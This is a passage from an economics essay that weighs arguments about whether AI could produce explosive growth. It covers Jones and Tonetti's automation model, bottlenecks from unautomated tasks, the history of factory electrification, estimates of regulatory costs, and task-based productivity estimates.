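Small changes matter a great deal when Φ is close to 1. At 0.90, long-run growth is 9%. At 0.97 it is 32%, and at 1 it has no limit. Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that uses observable quantities:

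Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + x/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output,

where x is the percentage of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year. With σ = 0.3, x = 1.7% and output growth of 3%, Φ is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or 0.98. If x were 1.75% instead, Φ would be exactly 1.

Jones and Tonetti estimated x by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. In the January version, they called this the weak link in their results. The method is too imprecise to distinguish 1.7% from 1.75%, so the simulations cannot show whether growth would eventually explode if past trends continued. The simulations are more informative about timing, because growth stays low for decades whether Φ is slightly above or slightly below 1.

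#### What the revisions show

The results changed between January and May 2026. Jones presented the May figures in slides at Stanford, calling the fast version "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

| Result | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious version: income above trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Cautious version: income above trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
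| Fast version: growth in 2040 | – | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Fast version: income in 2050 as a multiple of trend | – | 7.4 | 23.5 |

The cautious results barely changed between versions of the paper, although the inputs did. The estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve was at least five percentage points a year in January and at least three in March. By July, according to Bayesian Investor, the paper used σ = 0.2 and an automation rate of about 2%. The lower σ weakens the loop, but the faster automation strengthens it. With these values, the March approximation gives Φ = (0.5 + 1.25 × 2)/3, which is again 1. The results are stable partly because Jones and Tonetti fit each version to the same seventy years of fairly steady growth, so their stability is not strong evidence that the next forty years will look the same.

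The fast results are much less stable. Projected 2050 income, relative to trend, more than tripled between two versions about a month apart. Near an explosion, reaching the same growth rate a few years earlier greatly raises output at any given date. The value of σ also matters, even without feedback. MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity* quotes an early version in which free cognitive work raises output by 50% at σ = ½, while in the March version the gain is less than 20% at σ = 0.3.

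The largest difference, however, comes from choosing business or computers as the guide to how fast machines will improve. Jones and Tonetti describe these as extremes and expect a mixture. A forecaster unsure which is closer to the truth should give a very wide range for growth in 2050, even if they accept the rest of the model.

### Aiming research at the slow tasks

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objected that the model contains only one general stock of ideas, so more ideas improve machines at every task by the same proportion, whether or not the task is a bottleneck. Firms would surely put more effort into the bottlenecks. Besiroglu had made the same point in the debate. If AI makes office work cheap while robots remain clumsy, physical work becomes relatively expensive and investors put money into robots.

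This incentive could grow much stronger as automation proceeds. With perfect complements and reallocation, output is 1/f, where f is the share of tasks not yet automated, so automating one more percentage point of tasks raises output by about 0.01/f². The gain is 25 times larger at f = 10% than at f = 50%. Research on the last tasks could therefore become much more expensive and still be worth doing. Bottlenecks would last only if the difficulty of automating tasks rose faster than the reward, or if spending could not remove the obstacle.

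Overlapping obstacles weaken the incentive to remove any one of them. If a task faces both a shortage of data and a licensing rule, a firm that solves only the data problem gains nothing until someone changes the rule, so each firm may wait for others to act. Inventors also capture only part of the reward, since customers benefit from lower prices and competitors copy the method.

Clancy asked why incentives should work better in the future than they did in the past. As Americans became richer and wages rose, automating the remaining work became more valuable. Firms responded by spending more on research, but growth did not speed up. Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required expensive changes elsewhere. Engineers also had to design them, whereas just training an AI model with more computing power can improve its performance on many tasks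 at once.

Computing power can grow very quickly. Besiroglu claimed that the computation used to train AI systems had doubled every six months and risen about 100-million-fold over the previous decade. Doubling every six months for ten years would give only about a millionfold rise, so the two figures don't match, but either rate is far faster than the number of engineers could grow. Besiroglu expected enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks to arrive at most a few decades after enough to automate 20%.

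That would be fast automation but not necessarily explosive growth. As f fell from 80% to 10%, output would rise eightfold with perfect complements and 23-fold at σ = ⅓. Over twenty years, that averages 11% and 17% a year. Growth at σ = ⅓ would average 30% a year only if the rise took about twelve years. On Besiroglu's timetable, most of the explosive growth would have to come from automating the last tenth of tasks or from other sources, such as faster research.

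Self-driving cars show how long the last part of a problem can take to solve, even when the reward is large. Jones uses them as an example of slow automation, noting that more than twenty years have passed since autonomous vehicles competed in a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Most of the work on self-driving cars happened before AI reached its present abilities, so the example is weak evidence of how long similar problems will take from now on.

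### AI that improves AI

Jones and Tonetti's model does not separate research on AI from other research, so an idea for a better algorithm has the same effect as an idea for a better tractor. Coey argued that this leaves out the main reason AI developers expect rapid change, which is that better AI can speed up the development of still better AI.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models separate research sectors that improve one another. For example, better software can speed up chip research, and better chips can speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere produced infinite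 growth within six years, compared with about 40 years in Jones and Tonetti's fast version.

Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if machines take over tasks fast enough. The earlier formulas suggest that, across the whole economy at σ = 0.3, ten years of explosive growth might require f to fall to 16% of its starting level, which would take it from Jones and Tonetti's estimate of 19% to 3%. Machines would need to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the historical rate and about four times the rate in the fast version. Growth from better machines and additional capital, which this calculation leaves out, would lower the required rate. The two papers therefore disagree mainly about how quickly machines can remove bottlenecks, and less about whether bottlenecks matter.

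The condition for an explosion can also be stated in terms of an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers how much the flow of new technology rises when technology improves by 1% and outside inputs are held constant. If the flow rises by more than 1%, growth accelerates by itself. But this elasticity can change as technology improves, so growth might accelerate for a while and then fade. For example, AI research could speed up until it ran short of chips or useful data. Such a spurt could transform AI without producing a decade of explosive growth in the world economy.

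Adding AI researchers helps less if they get in one another's way. In the simplest account of self-improving AI, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points to limits on how much research can be done at once. Jones and Tonetti's model has no such limit, because doubling research spending doubles the flow of ideas. If doubling spending raised the flow by only 41%, with their other numbers unchanged, Φ in the fast version would fall from 2.06 to 1.03, barely enough for an explosion.

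AI could also make research more productive. Coey suggested that it might raise φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, and increase the return to extra research effort by helping them direct that effort better. If φ rose from −2 to −1, Φ in the cautious version would rise from 0.95 to 1.43, well past the point of explosion. Economists disagree about φ even for human research. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes work by Fort and coauthors finding that firms get, if anything, more ideas per dollar of research than they used to. But research spending has risen a lot and growth has not, so if ideas are no harder to find, something else has been holding growth back.

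Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could keep AI progress accelerating on its own: about 50% for better software, about 65% for better chip technology, and about 80% for producing more chips. The loops with higher chances depend more on factories, equipment and construction, where physical bottlenecks are more likely. The estimates are for accelerating AI progress, not explosive growth in output.

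Explosive growth might not require AI to improve itself. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation of production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically on its own. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. Besiroglu seems to hold a similar view. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Besiroglu and Erdil still expected explosive growth, but thought an intelligence explosion implausible and put their timelines at 2045 or later. By then they had founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work.

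This route requires enormous investment. Jones and Tonetti hold investment at 20% of output no matter how profitable new machines become. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes GATE, a model built at the research group Epoch AI. GATE supports much larger investments, and growth in it surges more easily than expected. If extra machines bring high returns, holding the investment rate fixed probably makes modeled growth too slow.

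### General-purpose workers

Coey also proposed adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that investment can increase. They could relieve the main constraint in the simulations, which is that people improve slowly. But the machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can already replace people completely at any task they do more cheaply, so digital workers would make a difference only if they could do tasks that other machines do badly. They could take over much of the remaining office work, for instance, but could not rewire a house. The objection therefore amounts to saying that AI could become good at many remaining tasks at once, instead of one after another as machines did in the past.

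Bayesian Investor makes that argument for physical work too. Bayesian Investor says AI changed about a decade ago from systems built for one task to systems whose learning carries over to others. The data behind Jones and Tonetti's estimates end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this change. Bayesian Investor expects robots to be able to do general labour about as well as a typical person around 2030, and thinks the cautious version implies the 2040s or later. Energy and other physical limits would then replace human labour as the main bottlenecks. The value of σ between human and automated tasks would matter much less, because people would do hardly any essential tasks.

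If the robots arrive on that schedule, the cautious version is clearly too slow. But Bayesian Investor mostly cites evidence about computer tasks, such as the growing length of tasks that AI can complete in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trend may not hold for robots. They also have to be reliable and cheap, and manufacturers have to build enough of them, before they can do much of the world's physical work.

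Coey also argues that even if people keep the last tasks, AI could raise growth by making them more productive at those tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine either replaces a person at a task or doesn't help with it. If machines never take over some tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If AI instead helped nurses, electricians and teachers become 5% more productive every year, long-run growth would be about 5%. Explosive growth would require people to become about 30% more productive each year at the work they still did, which is hard to imagine for long without automating most of that work.

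#### Which human work holds growth back

Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people might keep for decades include caring for a confused patient with dementia overnight, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. These kinds of work may affect growth very differently. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes Restrepo's (2025) study of an economy in which machines can do most production tasks. Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is necessary for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work is valuable, but output can grow without limit even if the amount of supplementary work stays the same. Given enough computing power, all the bottleneck work in Restrepo's economy is automated, while people may keep some of the supplementary work.

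By this definition, rewiring buildings looks like a bottleneck, since factories and data centres need wiring, while professional sport looks supplementary. Jones and Tonetti's production function does not make this distinction. With σ below 1 for every pair of tasks, a fixed amount of professional sport would eventually limit the output of everything else. Bayesian Investor similarly accepts that people may keep some care work and sport, but denies that an expanding industrial economy needs them.

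Restrepo's distinction removes some items from Clancy's list, but those items may still slow measured growth. Statisticians weight each product by how much people spend on it. If machines made goods almost free and people spent most of their income on live performances and human carers, measured growth could be modest even while factories expanded explosively. Two forecasters could then expect the same number of machines and still disagree about whether growth would be explosive.

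### Waiting, simulation and rules

More workers alone would not speed up some of the bottlenecks on Clancy's list, such as slow experiments and legal approval. Besiroglu replied that researchers could run many experiments in parallel and replace some with simulations, and that there would be strong incentives to lift rules that blocked large gains. Clancy thought these replies were speculative and depended on very powerful AI.

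Running experiments in parallel helps less when each experiment needs the results of the last. Different drugs can be tested at the same time, but each round of plant breeding depends on the round before. Suppose a breeder tests 100 varieties each season and breeds the next generation from the best one. If yields follow a bell curve, the best of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above. Testing a hundred times as many varieties would therefore make progress only about one and a half times as fast, because the breeder would still have to wait for each season's results before breeding the next generation.

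A simulation can replace a slow experiment if it is accurate enough. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein shapes in seconds, while measuring one in a laboratory could take biologists months or years. It learned from a large collection of shapes that scientists had measured over decades. Researchers may not have comparable data on how a new drug affects a patient over five years, in which case they would first need slow experiments to collect it. Simulation can then speed up later work, so the bottleneck from slow experiments should weaken gradually.

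Rules that reserve tasks for people could become looser or stricter. As other work gets cheaper, these rules cost everyone else more, and a government that keeps them forgoes more growth. But the Baumol effect also raises the share of income that goes to the protected workers, who then have more to lose and more money to spend defending the rules. Production of easily shipped goods can move to a country with looser rules, while patient care and construction mostly cannot. The incentives Besiroglu describes therefore seem strongest for traded goods and weakest for local services, which already employ many people and would make up more of the economy as goods became cheaper.

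Clancy objects that Besiroglu's replies assume very powerful AI. This objection is weaker than it sounds because the debate was about AI that could do most or all human tasks, but it has more force for the years before that point. If researchers need highly capable AI to simulate a clinical trial or redesign a factory, the trial and the factory will stay slow until that AI exists. Even then, people will need time to build the simulation, check it and persuade a regulator to accept it. Besiroglu's replies give reasons to think permanent bottlenecks are less likely, but they don't show that most bottlenecks would disappear within the same ten years.

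## What two centuries of automation show

Nobody can list every bottleneck, but all of them, even the unnoticed ones, hold down output. One way to estimate their combined effect is to measure the growth that earlier waves of automation produced. According to Jones, American income per person has grown by about 2.0% a year since 1880. Incomes rose about seventeenfold, and apart from the Depression and the Second World War, they stayed close to one trend line while electricity, industrial chemistry and computers spread through the economy.

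### What steady growth implies

Clancy's scepticism rests heavily on this record. Each of those technologies remade the material world, yet Clancy said in the debate that anyone looking for them on a chart of economic growth "would be hard pressed to see much of anything". The supposed conditions for explosive growth were already partly present. Firms could build as many cranes, industrial robots and calculating machines as they wanted, and the dockers, assembly workers and clerks they displaced moved to other work. Clancy inferred that models predicting explosive growth must leave something out, and the best guess was the little bottlenecks.

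The steadiness is more striking because research effort has grown so much. The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, according to EIG, while productivity growth lagged. Keeping computer chips improving at the same pace takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971.

Besiroglu attributed the same record to limited population growth. Earlier machines took over only small parts of production, so firms still needed people, whose numbers cannot grow by more than a few per cent a year. On this account, the need for human labour was one very large bottleneck that kept growth near 2%, and the twentieth century would be a poor guide to an economy in which AI had removed it.

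Both explanations fit the past equally well, because no economy has ever been able to manufacture workers. Their predictions differ once AI can do most human work but not all of it. Growth should then rise a great deal if the shortage of people was the main constraint, but much less if thousands of separate obstacles were responsible.

Jones suggests a third reading, in which the great inventions kept growth from slowing. Suppose the gains from steam and railways were fading by a percentage point just as electricity added one. Growth would stay at 2% even though electricity contributed half of it. Steady growth therefore doesn't show that bottlenecks cancelled most of the benefit of each new technology. But AI might likewise only keep growth at 2% for a while longer.

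### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to look inside the total. Before simulating the future, they used official American data to estimate how much past growth came from automation. Their data cover the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, farming from 1950 to 2021, and computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017. Total factor productivity (TFP) in private business grew 1.2% a year, which they divide into two parts:

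TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income × gap)

The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The baseline combines people's improvement with anything that raises productivity everywhere, such as higher-quality products.

Official statistics give TFP growth and capital's share of income, which averaged 35%, but not the baseline or the gap. Jones and Tonetti calculate the baseline from growth in output per worker, which was 2.3% a year after adjusting for changes in labour's share of income. Some of that growth happened only because automation left the same workers with fewer tasks to cover. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year and the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.3, this concentration accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points. That leaves a baseline of about −0.1%, so the gap must account for all the growth in TFP.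 The gap comes to 3.6 points a year, and it was at least 3.2 points in every industry they studied.

A baseline near zero is more plausible than it sounds because the official figures already exclude the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti say that a graduate today would probably be only slightly better than one in 1950 at inverting a matrix or writing an essay without a computer.

#### The assumption and the chatbot

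In this calculation, Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks people keep. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people but hard for machines. If firms automated tasks that took little labour, the concentration effect would be smaller, the baseline higher and the gap narrower. So 3.6 points is a minimum only if the assumption holds, and nobody has yet tested it directly.

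The calculation also needs the pace of automation, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to study each industry's history, but used ChatGPT instead. For motor vehicles, they asked it to list 100 essential tasks that factories already performed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then asked what fraction of each task machines did in 1957, 1967 and so on, and averaged the answers, weighting each task equally.

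Some of those fractions must be guesses, because it is unclear what evidence could show how much of factory management firms had automated by 1957. The instructions also exclude work that first appeared after 1950, such as repairing computers. If much of the new work went to people, the list overstates how quickly human tasks disappeared.

The results for private business depend heavily on these inputs:

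| Assumptions | Baseline (% a year, at most) | Gap (points a year, at least) | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3, ChatGPT's automation rate | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, half ChatGPT's rate | 1.1 | 0.1 | not given |

With half the automation rate, machines would have improved hardly any faster than people, and most growth would have come from the baseline.

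#### Freezing automation in 1950

The last column comes from a thought experiment by Jones and Tonetti in which machines kept improving at their historical pace, but firms could use them only for the tasks machines already did in 1950. Those tasks would have become very cheap and, because tasks are complements, made up a shrinking share of costs. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, when it was actually 42%. Further improvements in machines would then have added almost nothing to output. TFP would have risen by about 12% over the 73 years, whereas it actually rose by about 140%.

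The loss is smaller in the individual industries, where the freeze begins in 1987 in most cases. It is 57% of TFP growth in motor vehicles, about half in retail and software, and 20% in computers. In farming, where the freeze begins in 1950, it is 28%.

This experiment is the closest the paper comes to measuring how much unautomated tasks restrain growth, and the effect is very large. But Jones and Tonetti assumed much of that restraint by setting σ = 0.3 in advance, a value they took from a review of studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Other recent studies estimate 0.4 to 0.7, although Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks must be lower, because the studies also pick up firms switching tasks from people to machines. The experiment also assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly with no new tasks to use them on, which they acknowledge might not be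 true.

The main estimate has also changed. In the January version of the paper, the freeze removed essentially all TFP growth. At a talk in February, automation accounted for about half of past growth, according to Balsinde, in *Past Automation and Future AI*. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count as automation's contribution. Firms switch a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves nothing at first, and if only the switch counts, automation has contributed zero. The gains come later, because the machine keeps improving in a way the worker would not have.

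### The small share that goes to computers

Spending on computers provides a partial check on σ. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. If cheap computing easily replaced other inputs, firms would have shifted much of their spending to it. Instead, the share of American business income that pays for computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti regard this as what one would expect if σ is below 1.

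The fall in computers' share of income supports the idea of bottlenecks, but its size is harder to interpret. If computing had increased a hundredfold relative to output while computers went on doing the same tasks, then at σ = ½ their share would have fallen about a hundredfold, from 4.3% to 0.04%. It actually fell by less than a third. Computers presumably also took over many new tasks, which pushed their share back up. But a fixed set of tasks with σ of about 0.93, which implies far weaker bottlenecks, would produce the same fall. We therefore can't tell from the income share alone whether bottlenecks were strong but computers kept removing them, or were weak all along and stayed in place.

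### Forty years to electrify the factory

Electric power is the best-documented case of many small adjustments delaying a technology. Edison's first central generating stations opened in London and New York in 1882. Electric motors and lighting reached half of their eventual use only around the 1920s, according to Faster, Please!'s *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, which draws on the economic historian Paul David. David and Wright (1999) found in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

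The wait had several causes. Electricity had to become cheap, which required large power stations, longer transmission lines and enough customers to share the cost. Utilities also had to escape regulation by individual towns before they could build regional networks and attract investors. Their prices fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–17.

Factory owners had their own reasons to delay electrification. Their existing buildings still worked and were designed for steam or water power, with heavy overhead shafts and belts driving the machines. Many owners simply attached an electric motor to a section of shafting. This arrangement, called group drive, saved some energy but left the factory otherwise unchanged. The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Factories no longer needed walls strong enough to carry the shafts, so firms could build lighter,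 single-storey plants and arrange the machines in the order in which materials passed through them. They could also change one department without shutting down the rest. These changes usually required a new building, and firms finally built many of them during the investment boom of the 1920s. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

Cheap electricity was only part of the cause. More than a million people a year had immigrated from Europe before 1914, but the war interrupted this mass immigration and new laws in 1921 and 1924 ended it. Hourly industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective, and fewer workers left. David and Wright think the changes in power and labor reinforced each other, since a fast, tightly connected plant needs experienced workers who turn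 up reliably.

Clancy could cite the long delay, and Besiroglu the surge that followed. Most of the obstacles affected the same factories, so removing only one or two achieved little. Once enough were gone, productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main manufacturing industry groups within the same decade. This fits the view that when several bottlenecks affect the same tasks, they delay gains but don't prevent them.

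The effect on the whole economy was much smaller. Over the decade, TFP rose by 76% in manufacturing (5.8% a year), 14% in farming (1.3% a year) and 22% in the private economy as a whole (2.0% a year). Even in the best decade for factory electrification, sectors that changed more slowly kept economy-wide productivity growth close to 2% a year.

AI may spread faster in offices than electric motors did in factories, because much of it runs on computers and networks that firms already have. But a company that wants robots, automated laboratories or a different factory layout faces a choice more like that of factory owners in 1900, who had to decide whether to replace plants that still made money.

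### Attempts to measure an accumulation

Regulation is close to a natural test of Clancy's claim about accumulation, because there are many rules and few of them matter much to the economy individually. In *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations*, Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto (2020) estimated the total effect of federal rules on 22 American industries between 1977 and 2012. They measured regulation with RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in the federal code and uses the surrounding text to estimate which industries each rule affects. They used these counts, along with data on each industry's output and investment, to fit a model in which firms' spending on innovation drives growth and rules can distort that spending.

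They then ran the model with regulation held at its 1980 level. They estimated that the rules added after 1980 slowed growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year, and that without those rules the American economy would have been nearly 25% larger in 2012, a difference of about $4 trillion. If that is right, thousands of minor constraints together cost the economy more than almost any single policy could.

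Estimates of this kind are controversial. The Regulatory Review's *Considering Cumulative Regulatory Costs in Economic Analysis* (2019) quotes a warning from the Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators, about the "conceptual and methodological hurdles" in estimating total regulatory costs from the top down. The Service gave the example of a 2014 report for a manufacturers' association that used an index of regulation in place of the rules themselves. The Regulatory Review treats the work by Coffey and colleagues as a newer approach worth developing, but that work has some of the same weaknesses. Counting words gives a trivial reporting rule as much weight as a ban. Legislators may also regulate industries because those industries are already in trouble, which would make the rules look more harmful than they are. The study also counts lost output but not benefits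 such as cleaner air or fewer accidents, although that omission matters less for predicting growth in measured output.

The estimate could understate Clancy's bottlenecks for two reasons. The study leaves out state and local rules, which include most rules on occupational licensing and building permits. It also estimates only the cost of rules added since 1980, not the effect of removing older ones.

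Other research casts doubt on federal regulation as the main explanation for slow growth. According to EIG, Goldschlag and Tabarrok found that regulation could not by itself explain the decline in American business dynamism, the rate at which firms start, grow and close. The study by Fort and coauthors that found ideas no harder to come by followed American firms for more than four decades. It found that firms still turned ideas into growth about as well as they used to, but that a worsening trend common to all firms pulled down growth whatever their ideas. EIG suggests several possible causes, including ageing populations, slower spread of ideas between firms, and large companies that use political connections to keep out rivals. Many small obstacles could together produce a drag shared by every firm, but so could one large obstacle that nobody has identified.

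Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024), in *Bottlenecks*, measured a more specific kind of bottleneck. An industry often needs its suppliers to innovate before its own innovations pay off, so rapid progress in electronics may achieve little if other suppliers don't innovate too. They found that productivity growth had become more uneven across American industries. They estimate that manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if growth had stayed as even across industries as it was in 1977–87. A published reply, *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, objects that this account doesn't explain the main turning points since the Second World War, which were the slowdown after the early 1970s, the recovery in the mid-1990s and the second slowdown about ten years later.

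If the three economists are right about these bottlenecks, productivity should rise rapidly once the lagging industries catch up. They call this prediction "perhaps even rash" in Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*. AI that speeds up only some industries would make growth even more uneven, and productivity growth could disappoint for a while, as it did in the computer age.

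### When growth did speed up

The steady 2% record covers one country over about 140 years. Over longer periods, growth has accelerated enormously. Income per person hardly rose from one generation to the next before the Industrial Revolution, and Besiroglu argued that farming societies had probably grown much faster than hunter-gatherers. He therefore called accelerations roughly as large as the one in dispute "something of a historical norm". Guilds, bad roads, illiteracy and scarce fuel must have looked like serious bottlenecks in 1750, but growth still accelerated.

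Clancy accepted that such accelerations had happened but said economists don't usually attribute them to a sudden influx of intelligence. The accelerations were also slow. The Industrial Revolution took generations to bring growth to its modern rate, whereas explosive growth, as the debate defines it, requires growth to become ten times faster and stay that fast for a decade. Going from 0.2% to 2% a year also adds less than two percentage points, but going from 2% to 20% requires building, installing and learning to use new equipment at a pace no country has sustained.

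East Asian economies have come closest to explosive growth. Besiroglu cited Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and China, which grew by 10% to 15% a year in their fastest years. China's long boom mostly followed its 1978 reforms. An economy that grows 10% a year becomes about seventeen times larger in thirty years, an increase that took American income per person more than 140 years.

Catch-up growth is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the many-small-bottlenecks argument. Countries that were catching up had to train workers, pour concrete, connect power lines, rewrite laws and wait a season for crops to ripen. Economies can evidently grow at five times the American rate despite such obstacles, at least when governments want it badly enough and people save a large part of their income to pay for it.

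But these countries were copying others and could buy machines that had already been designed and tested, so they skipped most of the slow experiments on Clancy's list. Millions of people could also move from farms to factories, a gain that a country can make only once, and foreign customers bought much of what the factories made. Growth slowed as incomes approached those of the richest countries. The world as a whole has no richer economy to catch up with, although AI might create a similar backlog of designs if it produced good ones faster than firms could put them into use. Even then, 10% growth is half the debate's threshold for explosive growth and a third of the usual 30%.

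### Why the past fits opposite explanations

Most of these estimates start with observed growth, subtract the part that known causes explain, and attribute the rest, called the residual, to something else. Researchers can't tell from this residual whether bottlenecks held back fast machines or the machines were never very fast.

The accounting for private business illustrates the problem. With ChatGPT's automation rate, the equation gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2%. With half that rate, it gives 1.1 + 0.35 × 0.1, or about 1.1%. Both results match the recorded 1.2% within rounding. In the first case, machines improved rapidly and human tasks held output back. In the second, machines improved about as slowly as people, so human tasks had little rapid progress to hold back.

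Other economists have reached something like the second conclusion. Jones and Tonetti report that B. Jones and Liu estimated how productive machines had become at their tasks in American manufacturing and found that this productivity had grown little since 1960. B. Jones and Liu assumed that automation and better machines were the only sources of productivity growth, while Jones and Tonetti allow for others and also use the chatbot's estimates. Much of the disagreement about how fast machines improved therefore comes from assumptions that economists cannot test with the growth figures.

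The two explanations have different implications for AI. If machines improved quickly but strong bottlenecks held back growth, a technology that takes over the remaining human tasks could release a great deal of growth. If machines simply improved slowly, there is no held-back growth to release, and AI itself would have to bring faster progress. Evidence that bottlenecks were the main constraint in the past therefore also suggests that removing them would have a larger effect.

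Even a perfect measurement of past bottlenecks might not predict their effect on a faster economy, because a slow task reduces growth more when other tasks improve faster. Suppose tasks that make up 10% of costs never improve. If all the others improve by 2% a year, the slow ones take 0.2 points off growth, which economists would struggle to detect. If the others improve by 30% a year, the loss starts at 3 points and then rises. At σ = ½ with no reallocation, the slow tasks would account for 61% of costs after ten years, and growth would have fallen from 27% to about 12%. The 0.8 points that Coffey and colleagues attribute to regulation could therefore greatly understate how much the same rules would reduce growth in an economy full of capable AI.

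Other changes could weaken old constraints. A shortage of engineers slowed both electrification and computing, and AI that can do engineering would ease it. Coey objects more generally that numbers fitted to the last forty years may no longer hold if the way people do research changes. Jones also acknowledges this possibility. He describes AI as in some sense the latest in a line of technologies like electricity and the internet, but says it might differ because it automates intelligence itself. Automating intelligence would not by itself shorten a growing season or a five-year drug trial. For most of the last two centuries, the supply of skilled people ran short first, so growth was too slow to show how much such limits can constrain it.

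## Estimates built up from tasks

National growth figures record only a total, so many economists build their estimates of AI's effect from individual tasks. They usually take the tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the work of nearly a thousand occupations. They estimate how much time or money AI saves on each task, weight each saving by the wages employers pay for that work, and add up the results. The sum is an estimate of how much AI could raise productivity once firms have adopted it. Most of these studies assume adoption will take about ten years.

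Haskel and Corrado call the method "task accounting". They cite estimates of 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra annual growth in labour productivity, or output per hour of work. Over ten years, the lowest would raise output per hour by 1.2% and the highest by 41%. Even the highest estimate is far below explosive growth, but bottlenecks are only part of the reason.

### One formula, two answers

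The lowest estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), which first circulated in 2024. The paper uses Hulten's theorem, so the gains on separate tasks add up, and the estimate is the product of four numbers. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel 2024) puts different numbers into the same formula and gets a result almost ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
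|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could help with | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Fraction of those tasks on which AI will pay for itself | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour cost on each task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Rise in TFP over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

The share of tasks that AI could help with makes the most difference. The 19.9% figure covers tasks that a language model could speed up significantly. The 60% figure comes from a study that rated the abilities each job requires. It is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is close to the share of GDP.

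The 23% comes from a study of computer vision that compared the cost of an AI system with the wages it would save, using the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel object that prices will fall over ten years. If computing gets 22% cheaper each year, AI will save more than it costs on about half of the tasks by the end of the decade. If the cost halves each year, that share rises to about 80%. The estimates of savings differ because Acemoglu averaged a 40% gain for analysts and a 14% gain for customer-service staff in their first month with an AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel added a 56% gain for programmers and replaced the 14% with the roughly 25% that the customer-service staff reached later.

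This formula includes bottlenecks only as tasks that AI doesn't change. In Acemoglu's version, AI changes 4.6% of the economy in ten years and the other 95% adds nothing to the gain, but the slow tasks don't hold back the fast ones. Because the savings are so small, allowing for slow tasks to hold back fast ones, by setting the elasticity of substitution σ at ½ instead of 1, would change the ten-year total by less than 0.05 percentage points.

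The formula also cannot produce explosive growth, whatever numbers go into it. If AI could help with every task, paid for itself on all of them and cut labour costs to zero, the formula would give 57% over ten years, or less than 5% a year. A low result from this method is therefore poor evidence against explosive growth. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* similarly objects that the paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. Aghion and Bunel also leave out AI's effect on research, and say so. They expect the extra growth to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI.

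*Miracle or Myth?*, a paper published by the OECD, accounts for what industries buy from one another and estimates 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year. That range is well above Acemoglu's 0.07, and its upper end is close to Aghion and Bunel's 0.68.

### From 100,000 conversations to the whole economy

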